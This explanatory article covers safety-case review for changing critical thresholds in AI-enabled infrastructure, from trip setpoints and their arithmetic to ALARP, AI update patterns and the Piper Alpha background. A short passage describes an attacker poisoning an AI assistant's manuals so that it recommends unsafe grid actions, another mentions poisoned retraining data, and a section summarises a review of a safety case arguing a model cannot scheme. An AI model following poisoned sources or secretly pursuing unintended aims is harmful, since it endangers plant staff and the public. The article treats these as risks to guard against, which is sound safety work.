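# Safety case review for changes to critical thresholds in AI-enabled infrastructure

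## What critical thresholds are and how AI affects them

Safety case review for threshold changes is a proposed rule for critical infrastructure that artificial intelligence (AI) helps to run. Such infrastructure operates within numerical limits, such as the pressure at which a chemical plant shuts itself down or the voltage at which a generator disconnects from the grid. Under the rule, the organisation in charge could change one of these limits only after writing a safety case and having outsiders review it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators in some industries already have similar rules, but no known authority imposes this one on all AI-enabled infrastructure.

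In *SoK*, a survey of AI security risks, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) use "critical infrastructure" to mean systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. Their examples range from energy and water to hospitals and banks. Within such a system, a critical threshold is a numerical limit that, if set wrongly, could allow a serious accident or a loss of essential service. Many numbers in a control room are not critical thresholds. A badly chosen fuel efficiency target, for example, mainly wastes money.

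### The layers of limits

Critical thresholds usually come in layers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body for nuclear matters, describes them for a reactor in its 2022 guide, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. The thresholds protect the metal cladding around the fuel. Above a certain cladding temperature, the fuel may release significant amounts of radioactive material. That temperature is the safety limit, the value of a physical quantity beyond which nobody can rule out harm. The plant monitors the coolant temperature and infers the cladding temperature from it, using a relationship from the safety analysis.

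In normal operation, the control system and the staff keep the coolant within a steady range. If it drifts above that range, it triggers an alarm and the staff try to bring it back. The operational limit is somewhat higher, and the plant should not pass it in normal operation. The trip setpoint is higher still, and is the measured value at which a protection system acts automatically, for instance by shutting down the reactor. The safety limit is above all of these.

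A trip is needed even when staff are watching the alarms, partly because people miss things. In *Control systems*, its guidance for chemical plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive typically assumes that a person will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred. A trip also acts faster than a person, as the example below shows.

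The trip setpoint has to sit short of the safety limit because neither measurement nor machinery is perfect. A sensor may read low. Valves take time to close, so the temperature or pressure keeps rising after the trip has started. The distance that engineers leave for such things is called margin. American law makes the purpose explicit for reactors: the operator must choose the setting so that automatic action corrects the abnormal situation before the plant exceeds the safety limit. ("Operator" means the organisation legally responsible for running a system, not the person at the controls.)

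The nuclear industry learned this partly from its own mistakes. An older edition of the International Society of Automation's setpoint standard, ISA (2000), records cases in which the setpoint equaled the legal limit, with no apparent margin for error. In other cases, engineers had put the setpoint so near the end of the instrument's range that drift, the gradual change in an instrument's readings between calibrations, moved the setpoint out of range and made the trip impossible.

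### Working out a setpoint

A hypothetical pressure vessel may rupture above 100 bar. In the worst upset the designers can foresee, pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second and keeps rising for 8 seconds after the trip starts, which adds 4 bar. The designers allow another 1 bar for uncertainty in their analysis. The trip must therefore start by the time the true pressure reaches 95 bar, which engineers call the analytical limit.

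The protection system sees only the measured pressure. Suppose that three independent errors affect the measurement: 1.5 bar from the sensor, 1.0 bar from the electronics and 0.8 bar from drift. It would be excessively gloomy to assume that all three are at their worst, in the same direction, at the same moment. Engineers therefore combine independent random errors as the square root of the sum of their squares:

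√(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = √3.89 ≈ 1.97 bar

Subtracting this from 95 bar gives 93.03, so the setpoint may be at most about 93.0 bar. Adding the errors directly would have given 3.3 bar and a setpoint of 91.7 bar. IEC (2002), the international standard on reactor trip setpoints, covers both methods.

| Layer | Value in the example | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operating range | 80–85 bar | The control system holds the pressure steady |
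| Alarm | 88 bar | Staff receive a warning and intervene |
| Trip setpoint | 93.0 bar | The protection system shuts off the feed |
| Analytical limit | 95 bar | Latest true pressure at which the trip may start |
| Safety limit | 100 bar | Rupture becomes possible |

In the worst upset, the pressure climbs from the alarm level to the trip level in ten seconds, too fast for a person to diagnose anything. In a slow upset, with pressure rising half a bar per minute, the staff would have ten minutes and could probably avoid the trip.

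The square-root formula is valid only under certain conditions, and a reviewer would spend most of the time checking them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a version of the formula in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Each random error term must be wide enough to cover the real error with 95 per cent probability, at a 95 per cent confidence level. If the data are insufficient for that, the operator must use a bounding estimate and document the reasons. Errors that are not random, or that depend on one another, must be combined differently, usually by simple addition. If the vessel's sensor always read 0.5 bar low because of where it was mounted, the full 0.5 bar would be subtracted from the setpoint, lowering it to about 92.5 bar.

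A seemingly minor assumption about instrument drift can change a setpoint. The NRC gives the example of an instrument whose maker specifies drift of 0.25 per cent of its span every six months, but which the plant calibrates only every 24 months. An analyst could add the drift from the four periods or take the square root of the sum of their squares. For a gauge spanning 160 bar, adding gives 1.6 bar, while the square-root method gives the 0.8 bar used above. Putting 1.6 bar into the formula lowers the vessel's setpoint to about 92.6 bar, even though nothing about the vessel has changed.

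NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (1996), a draft of an earlier version of the same guide, lists faults that NRC staff found in American operators' requests to extend calibration intervals to 24 months. Some operators used too little drift data, discarded valid readings as outliers, or assumed a normal distribution that could not be verified. These are all faults in handling data, so a model trained on plant data could inherit them.

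A larger margin also causes more needless shutdowns. A setpoint of 91.7 bar protects the vessel better than one of 93.0 bar, but it is closer to the everyday swings of the process, which will trip it more often. The IAEA wants enough room between normal values and safety settings to avoid "undesirably frequent actuation" of the safety systems. At a power station or a water works, a needless trip can itself cut off an essential service. Operators therefore have good reasons besides commercial ones for wanting to move a threshold, and AI gives them new ways to do so.

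### Four ways AI bears on a threshold

Much of the AI that utilities now use does not directly involve thresholds. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance planning and demand forecasting among its uses at electricity companies. When AI does involve a threshold, it may recommend a new value, calculate the value continuously, run the plant closer to a fixed value, or have its own threshold.

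Recommending a value is the most familiar of these, since an engineer can still refuse it. The documented example is from research on protective relays, which watch the current on a power line and disconnect the line when there is a fault. To choose a relay's settings, engineers need the largest and smallest fault currents it could meet, and these depend on which lines and generators are in service. *Fast Searching of Extreme Operating Conditions for Relay Protection Setting Calculation* (2025) combines a graph neural network, a model suited to data about connected points, with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, to find the conditions that produce these extremes quickly. Speed matters because a large grid has many combinations to search. If the search misses the condition with the weakest fault current, engineers may set the relay too high to detect that fault.

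An engineer's power to refuse a recommendation is also a weaker safeguard under pressure. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and tired staff accept it because it looks like correct procedure. This may alter protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring systems.

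When a limit is calculated continuously, nobody makes a separate decision to change it. An overhead power line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags, and wind cools it. Grid companies used to assume bad weather and fix one conservative limit. With dynamic line rating, they recalculate the limit as the weather changes. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* that several countries use the technique. A project manager at Energinet, the Danish grid operator, said in Enlit World's *Energinet’s dynamic line rating improves overhead capacity by up to 30%* that "we can go closer to the limit" because the company can calculate in real time where the limit lies. The calculation can be done with or without AI. Eurelectric's *GE Vernova* (2026) describes a commercial product that forecasts line capacity using machine learning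 and weather data.

The usual gain is smaller than Energinet's best case. *Dynamic Line Rating on Overhead Lines*, by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, puts it at about 10 per cent over a fixed rating for 90 per cent of the time. If the rating is too high, grid staff may have to reroute power or change which generators run. A single wrong rating is more likely to cost money than to cause a blackout, so it is debatable whether every line rating is a critical threshold. The case for treating ratings as critical is stronger when many lines could have wrong ratings on the same hot, still afternoon.

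AI can also bring a plant closer to a limit without anyone changing the limit. The best-documented case is from American nuclear power, described in slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2023). Blue Wave AI Labs makes software that predicts how near a reactor core is to its thermal limits. At one reactor, the ratio of power density to its permitted maximum had climbed to 0.975, and the operator faced having to cut power. Blue Wave's model predicted about 0.92. The company ranked the core's detectors by how suspect they were and identified seven with problems. When the operator bypassed them, the reading fell to 0.955, and after a recalibration with a movable probe it fell to 0.92, as predicted.

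This appears to be the 2023 episode at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the project, the vendor and the department that funded it. Still, the recalibration was a physical check on the model, which the model passed. The IAEA gave the forecasting tool an innovation award in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. The commercial motive is explicit in one slide's heading, "Excessive margin is overspending".

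Better measurement of this kind could then move a threshold. Suppose an AI model cut the sensor error on the hypothetical vessel from 1.5 bar to 0.5. The same formula would then allow a setpoint of about 93.6 bar instead of 93.0. But a setpoint calculation needs a bound that holds 95 per cent of the time. The accuracy Blue Wave quotes for its virtual detectors, within 3 per cent, doesn't supply one because it is an average over 172 detectors, and it comes from a model trained on one reactor. The slides also list "dynamic thresholding" for the detectors' trip units among the project's outcomes, without naming a plant that uses it.

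Finally, an AI model can have a decision threshold, the score at which its output triggers an alarm or an action. In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026), researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether the measurements of current reaching a transformer's relay were genuine or faked by an attacker. The model ran fast enough to meet the relay's timing requirements. Someone must choose the score that counts as an attack for any such classifier. If the relay ignores measurements that the model flags, setting the threshold too low could leave a real fault connected, while setting it too high would let an attacker switch off a healthy transformer.

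Rare events make that choice harder. A detector might catch 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, staff will see about a hundred false alarms for each attack detected. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. The vessel calculation has no direct counterpart here, because there is no safety limit in bar or degrees from which an engineer could subtract the errors.

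Decision thresholds may nonetheless spread into protection. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies expect that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience, but they advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Retraining a model, which means adjusting it with new data, can also change how it behaves while every visible setting stays the same. The DistilBERT researchers warn that an attacker who slipped malicious data into the updates could degrade detection over time, and a log of threshold values would not reveal the degradation.

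### The proposed rule

Under the rule, the operator may change a critical threshold only after an independent review has accepted a safety case for the change. The rule applies where AI recommends, calculates or acts on the threshold, or helps to run the system that the threshold protects.

A change means any new value, higher or lower, because a stricter setpoint can also cause harm by stopping an essential service. Temporary changes count, and the IAEA already asks for at least the same level of assessment and approval for them as for permanent ones. Disabling a trip also counts, because it amounts to setting the trip at infinity. The rule also covers a new method of calculating a threshold, a new decision threshold in a model whose output can trigger or block a protective action, and the retraining of a model that calculates a threshold or can trigger or block such an action. Running closer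 to an unchanged limit does not count, so the rule would not cover the Limerick episode, in which the operator revised its view of which detectors to trust and left the limit alone. This is a sizeable gap, because running closer to an unchanged limit is the use of AI with the best record of actual deployment.

The operator writes the safety case, and the reviewers must be people who neither wrote it nor answer to anyone who did. A regulator's staff would qualify, and an outside body might, but a safety department under the manager who proposed the change would not. Reviewers also need evidence, which may be scarce for AI systems. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

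Because review is the "only route" for changing a threshold, operators have no discretion to bypass it. A plant manager could not raise a setpoint on a model's advice, however good the advice. The rule also covers vendor updates. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in, and they expect future devices to include AI for modifying control. HSE warns that a remote diagnostic link can affect safety functions by altering software or parameters. A supplier could send an update that changes a threshold, but the operator could not put it into service before the review.

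The rule would also prevent automatic adjustment, and this is its most restrictive effect. Nobody can review a safety case every hour, so dynamic ratings would have to stop on any line whose limit counts as critical. Reviewers could instead approve the calculation method once and let the software set the hourly values, but that would be a different rule, which already has its own name.

Safety case review is a form of change control, meaning a set of rules on who may change a system, after what checks and with whose approval. The proposal has five main alternatives.

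- Prior approval without a safety case: a regulator must agree to each change before it takes effect, but does not demand a full safety case.
- Method approval: a regulator approves how the operator calculates a limit, and the operator then updates the value.
- Screening: the operator tests a change against written criteria to decide whether it needs prior approval.
- Management of change: the operator assesses and authorises changes under its own procedure, which regulators inspect without approving each case.
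- Pre-approved change plans: a regulator permits specified future changes in advance, provided that they stay within stated bounds and pass stated tests.

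## How a safety case for a threshold change is built and reviewed

The arithmetic for raising the hypothetical vessel's trip setpoint from 93 to 94 bar could fit on half a page. In a safety case, the operator must also explain why it is the right arithmetic and why nothing else about the plant makes 94 bar dangerous. *Safety cases* (2026), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, asks for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence.

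### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the trip will start before the true pressure passes 95 bar". Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as calibration records or timed valve tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, calibration certificates support the claim only if the argument explains why a sensor's errors will be no larger on a hot vessel than they were on a workbench.

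Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published template for AI safety cases that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a maximum accident rate, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper also presumes that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. If a reviewer cannot decide whether a 94 bar trip is safe for the vessel, the trip therefore stays at 93 bar.

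Context is the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as which vessel it concerns and what the vessel contains. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without proving it. For example, the vessel's analytical limit of 95 bar depends on the assumption that pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second in the worst upset. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. According to the online vocabulary of fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any part of a case, including the evidence and the assumptions.

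### Two notations

Safety cases usually run to many documents, so authors often draw the main argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a notation for these diagrams, dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. GSN has six main elements.

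| Element | Shape | Example from the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The trip starts before the true pressure passes 95 bar |
| Strategy (a step of argument) | Parallelogram | Combine the instrument errors by the square-root formula |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Calibration records for the instruments |
| Context | Rounded box | The vessel, its contents and its operating range |
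| Assumption | Oval marked A | Pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The international standard allows the formula for independent errors |

A solid-headed arrow runs from each goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs from the goal to its context. The standard forbids loops, so an author could not argue that the vessel stays below 88 bar because its controller is reliable, and that the controller is reliable because the vessel stays below 88 bar.

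Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is simpler than GSN and uses only the three kinds of element in its name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument element as a rule that connects what people know to what they are claiming. Safety case writers put context and assumptions into the wording of the claims, or attach them to the argument as extra claims. In GSN, a writer may place a solution directly beneath a goal without a strategy, whereas CAE has a separate place for the argument, which makes a missing one easier to spot.

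The choice of notation matters less than the amount written about it might suggest. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS), treats Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and claim trees as similar techniques, and claim trees are closely related to Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

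### A case for 94 bar

Suppose the operator has installed an AI optimiser, software that adjusts the vessel's temperature and feed to get more product. Its recommended settings are hotter than the present ones and would raise the top of the normal pressure range from 85 to 88 bar. With the trip at 93 bar, ordinary swings in pressure would shut the plant down too often. The operator therefore fits better instruments and proposes raising the trip setpoint to 94 bar.

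The new instruments have errors of 0.6 bar from the sensor, 0.5 bar from the electronics and 0.4 bar from drift. The same formula as before gives:

√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = √0.77 ≈ 0.88 bar

Subtracting this from 95 bar permits a setpoint of up to about 94.1, so 94 bar passes with about 0.1 bar to spare.

All of this supports only the claim that a working trip will act in time. The calculation leaves out how often the plant will need the trip and how often the trip will fail. Engineers call each occasion when a trip must act a "demand". Suppose the vessel now produces 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. If every failure leads to an accident, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. Running closer to the limit raises demands to 0.5 a year and the accident rate to 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 a year, which exceeds the operator's target, assumed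 here to be 0.002 a year.

Over 20 years of service, the chance of an accident would rise from about 2 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A relief valve would lower both figures, but the second would still be about five times the first. Better instruments would not help, because the trip would still fail once in 100 demands even if they were perfect. The operator has to reduce the demands, improve the trip, or both.

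| Option | Demands a year | Trip failures | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present operation, trip at 93 bar | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Trip at 94 bar, optimiser as proposed | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.005 |
| Trip at 94 bar, optimiser capped at 87 bar | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.002 |
| Trip at 94 bar, more reliable trip | 0.5 | 1 in 250 | 0.002 |
| Trip at 94 bar, cap and more reliable trip | 0.2 | 1 in 250 | 0.0008 |

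The proposed rule catches this problem only because the setpoint moves, so it would miss the same rise in demands if the trip stayed at 93 bar.

Suppose that the operator chooses the cap. The top claim is now that the vessel will have no more than 0.002 accidents a year with the trip at 94 bar and the optimiser in use. At least four claims have to support it:

- The trip starts in time. The evidence is the setpoint calculation, the calibration records and the valve tests.
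- The plant needs the trip no more than 0.2 times a year. The evidence is simulated upsets and the history of alarms.
- The trip fails no more than once in 100 demands. The evidence is the record of past tests.
- The optimiser cannot take the vessel above 87 bar in normal running.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways to support the claim about the optimiser. A control-based claim relies on a restriction outside the model. One of their examples is a system that "cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". An intrinsic claim relies on the model's own trained behaviour. For the vessel, the operator could install a fixed limiter that blocks any request above 87 bar, and a reviewer could test it like any other piece of equipment. Without the limiter, the reviewer would have to judge what the optimiser will do in untested conditions.

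### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an operator that meets its target may still have to reduce risk further. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes the duty as reducing risk to people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is usually called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has to look for further safety measures and may reject one only if the money, time or trouble it takes outweighs its benefit.

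There is dispute over how far the cost of a safety measure must outweigh its benefit before an operator may reject it. Under the "gross disproportion" test, the operator must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called this test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In 2025, a taskforce on nuclear regulation made a recommendation on the issue, which the firm considered important well beyond the nuclear industry.

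Some faults in the vessel's trip stay hidden until somebody tests it, so testing twice as often roughly halves the chance that it will fail when needed. With the optimiser capped at 87 bar, that would cut the accident rate from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. If an accident would cost £20 million, counting deaths and injuries, the benefit is £20,000 a year. Suppose the extra tests cost £40,000 a year in lost production, twice the benefit. The operator may decline them if the cost only has to exceed the benefit, but must carry them out if the cost has to be grossly disproportionate and "gross" means at least three times the benefit.

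An ALARP argument also involves comparing different designs, which the trade calls "optioneering". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* has separate appendices on optioneering and cost-benefit analysis. The timing of the comparison matters because an operator that has already bought the optimiser has a reason to reject every alternative. ONR lists ALARP arguments "bolted on" after the decision among the symptoms of a poor safety case.

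### The review, step by step

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the organisation reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. At a hazardous plant, the decision often lies with both the operator's safety committee and a regulator. Reviewers in different industries ask much the same questions, though the arrangements differ.

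The author first asks what would have to be true for 94 bar to be safe, and what evidence there is for each condition. ONR holds the operator legally responsible even when contractors do the work, so the optimiser's supplier could provide data but could not own the case. ONR also expects the people who will use a case to help prepare it, which at this plant would include the staff who answer the alarms. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that ONR expects this because it wants practical documents that support safe operation, and thinks too many cases exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

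Since June 2026, ONR has also expected operators to be open about any use of AI to draft a case, compile its arguments or carry out safety analysis. If the figure of 0.2 demands a year came from an AI model, the author should say so and explain how somebody checked it.

The independent reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. SCSC particularly recommends doing this as a dialogue, in which people challenge the argument and its author must answer. A reviewer of the vessel's case might raise the following doubts.

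| Doubt | What it challenges | Consequence if the doubt is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter contents build up pressure faster | Assumption of 0.5 bar per second | At 0.6 bar per second, the setpoint can be at most 93.3 bar |
| Heat pushes all the instrument errors the same way | Use of the square-root formula | The errors add up to 1.5 bar, and the setpoint can be at most 93.5 bar |
| The steel is weaker when hotter | Safety limit of 100 bar | If the limit is really 99 bar, the setpoint can be at most 93.1 bar |
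| The optimiser's six-month trial was too short | Evidence for 0.2 demands a year | The true rate could be as high as six a year |

The doubt about how fast pressure rises is the most worrying, because the optimiser's purpose is to run the vessel hotter. With the trip at 94 bar, the spare 0.1 bar would cover a rise of about 0.515 bar per second, only 3 per cent faster than the author assumed. The operator would need a new analysis of the worst upset at the higher temperature, even if the old analysis was sound for the old temperature.

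If a trial of T years passes without a demand, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below 3/T a year. A half-year trial without a demand therefore rules out only rates above six a year. Showing directly that the rate is below 0.2 a year would take 15 years without a demand, with the optimiser unchanged throughout. The claim will therefore depend on simulation and on counts of milder events such as alarms. The reviewer should examine most closely how well the simulation matches the plant.

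A reviewer should also look at earlier changes. ONR warns of safety cases that take too little account of the cumulative impact of many modifications. If the trip setting had gone from 92 to 93 bar two years earlier, based on a different improvement, the reviewer would want to know whether both calculations relied on the same spare margin.

A safety committee, typically a panel of senior staff and sometimes outside members, asks whether the company should want the change at all. The new instruments would be useful even if the trip stayed at 93 bar, where the vessel could withstand a pressure rise of 0.64 bar per second. Moving to 94 bar uses that improvement to increase production, and the company should explain to the committee why it wants to do this.

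The committee also has to consider how the change affects staff. With normal pressure reaching 88 bar, the old alarm at 88 would sound constantly. Raising it to 90 would leave eight seconds instead of ten between alarm and trip in the worst upset, and eight minutes instead of ten in a slow one. With the cap at 87 bar, the alarm could be set at 89, and staff would still have ten minutes in a slow upset.

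The regulator checks whether the operator has met its legal duties, including any fixed limits on risk and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. It need not repeat every calculation. ONR tells inspectors to concentrate on whether logical argument, supported by evidence, demonstrates safety. Where the regulator's staff also act as the independent reviewer, the independent and regulatory reviews become one step. The later discussion of cracked bricks at Hunterston B shows how ONR reviews a real limit.

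A review usually ends in acceptance, rejection or acceptance with conditions. A reviewer could accept the change outright if the operator only fitted the better instruments and moved the trip to 94 bar without running any hotter, because demands would not rise and needless shutdowns would probably fall. The reviewer should reject the original proposal because its expected accident rate is two and a half times the target. The reviewer could accept the version with the cap on conditions such as a tested limiter at 87 bar, an alarm at 89 bar, a fresh analysis of the worst upset and a monthly count of alarms. Conditions are only useful if somebody checks that the operator keeps to them. Even a full review can miss the real danger, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

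### What triggers a new review

An approval covers only the plant that the case describes. ONR expects the author to state any limits on a case's validity, including time periods and assumptions. Its listed reasons for changing a case include plant modifications and revised fault analysis. Even without an obvious reason for change, it expects a full periodic review at least every ten years, unless the operator can justify a longer gap.

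Ten years is a long time for software. Buhl and colleagues sketch a tighter arrangement for an AI system, in which the safety case allows for one year of expected improvement in how people use the model, plus a set amount of further training. The developer must write a new case once the system exceeds either allowance. A plant operator could similarly name the optimiser version, the range of feedstocks and the largest calibration drift that the case allows.

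Choosing a trigger based on accidents or near misses is hard. Suppose the reviewer orders a new review if the trip has to act twice in one year. If the true rate is 0.2 demands a year, that will happen by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of years, so unnecessary reviews will be rare. But if the true rate is 0.5, which exceeds the target, it will still happen in only about 9 per cent of years. The plant could easily run for a decade at more than twice the target without setting off the trigger. Alarms are more frequent than trips, so a rising count of alarms would give an earlier warning.

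Retraining the optimiser needs its own trigger for review. The proposed rule does not cover it because the optimiser only decides how hard to run the plant. The supplier could retrain the optimiser every month without a review unless the approval required a new one after retraining.

### Arguing that an AI system stays safe after an update

Researchers disagree about how well traditional safety cases suit AI. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional method relies on precise specifications and on systems that stay fixed after approval. But developers of modern AI discover much of what a model can do after training it, and a supplier may update the model without the user's knowledge. Feakins and colleagues think that the established methods still apply and that AI developers have borrowed too little from them. They mainly object that developers tend to write the case at deployment, after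 making the important choices. They contrast this with aircraft, whose safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step.

Both are partly right about the vessel. Most of its hazards are ordinary pressure and steel hazards, and a limiter outside the optimiser prevents much of the new difficulty from affecting them. However, the limiter does not determine how often the vessel will reach the trip, because an updated optimiser could swing the temperature more sharply while keeping the pressure below 87 bar.

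Lee and colleagues offer a "continuous-evolution pattern" for such updates, a reusable outline of an argument. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. To support it, the author shows that:

- the update went through a formal change-control procedure, with a way to return to the old version;
- the new version does no worse than the old one, or than another chosen system, on safety tests;
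- safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, stay within bounds fixed in advance;
- a dated record exists of who rechecked the case and approved it.

At the plant, the tests could be a fixed set of simulated upsets, and the indicator could be the monthly number of alarms. This outline is sensible, particularly because it requires the bounds to be set before the results come in. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring in operation.

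The pattern's criterion for comparing versions, "no statistically significant degradation", is too weak, because a small test can easily miss a real degradation. Suppose the old optimiser lets pressure reach the alarm in 10 of 1,000 simulated upsets, and the new one does so in 16. The new version failed 60 per cent more often, but the difference is not statistically significant. The results are also compatible with a failure rate more than twice the old one. A better test would require the author to show, with stated confidence, that any worsening is smaller than an agreed amount. Lee and colleagues use that kind of test in another of their patterns, which compares an AI system with the people or software it replaces.

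Small losses can also build up if each version only has to match the one before it. Five updates that each make the system 10 per cent worse leave it about 60 per cent worse than the version the reviewer approved. The operator can avoid this by comparing every update with the approved version. The pattern still needs a trial on a real plant, because the paper's worked case study applies the pattern for comparing AI with people to an AI system that scores bids for government contracts.

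Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a real AI safety case in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued in the published case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it only as research, which affects how complete it needed to be. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, and several of the gaps they found would be just as serious in a safety case for a pressure vessel.

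The published case did not define the system clearly. The claim might have covered only the trained model, or also the surrounding software, the tools the model could use and the people supervising it. The case also left out what would happen when the company updated the model. The setting was vague too, since "internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The equivalent at the plant would be a case that referred to "the optimiser" without giving its version, the equipment it could control or who could overrule it.

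The case also lacked firm validity boundaries, the conditions beyond which an argument no longer holds. DeepMind had limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues found this limit informal and not tied to anything measurable. More fundamentally, they noted that some of the abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make the product more useful, so the developer would be working to increase them. The optimiser's supplier is in a similar position, because customers pay for the optimiser to run plants closer to their limits.

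The reviewers also wanted explicit triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. They warned that without a way to keep it valid, a safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

Their review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and produced a single round of comments. An optimiser for one vessel is much simpler than a general-purpose model. But if its supplier retrained it every month, and each review took only a tenth as much work, someone would have to spend two days a week reviewing it for as long as the plant used it.

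## Why Britain adopted safety cases, and how the Nimrod review failed

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, but extended them to offshore oil only after the Piper Alpha disaster. Piper Alpha was a large North Sea production platform run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, condensate, a light flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, leaked in the platform's gas compression module. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the resulting explosion knocked out the main power supply and disabled the control room. The fire destroyed the platform, and 167 men died.

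Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance. The proposed rule covers temporary changes like this, even if a protective device is out of service for only a day. Piper Alpha already had a permit system for such work, but the staff did not follow it properly.

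### The reasoning behind the Cullen report

Until then, the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety largely through detailed rules, and its inspectors checked platforms against them. Cullen sharply criticised both the inspectors and Occidental, and also thought the approach itself was wrong. Detailed rules deal with the hazards their writers thought of, on the kind of platform they had in mind. An operator can follow every rule and still have a dangerous platform, and after an accident it can say that it complied.

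The operator's engineers know which valves stick and what lies on the other side of each wall. Cullen therefore wanted the operator to find the hazards, decide how to control them, and convince a regulator that the controls were good enough. Regulators call this goal-setting, because the law sets a goal, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and the operator has to show how it will meet it. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to Parliament that November (Hansard, 1990). The operator would keep primary responsibility for safety and write the case, and the regulator would review it.

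The government immediately accepted all 106 of the report's recommendations (Barrell, 1992). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over the Department of Energy's safety role. One weakness of the new arrangement was that the organisation that knows the plant best also wants to keep it running, so much depends on how carefully someone else reads its safety case.

### What an offshore operator must do before a change

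HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recounts how the offshore safety case regulations have changed since the first ones in 1992. Operators originally had to write a new case every three years. Since 2005, each installation has had a single case for its whole life, which the operator revises as the installation changes. HSE's *Thorough review inspection guide* explains that the operator must also review the entire case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The current version of the regulations, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven workers.

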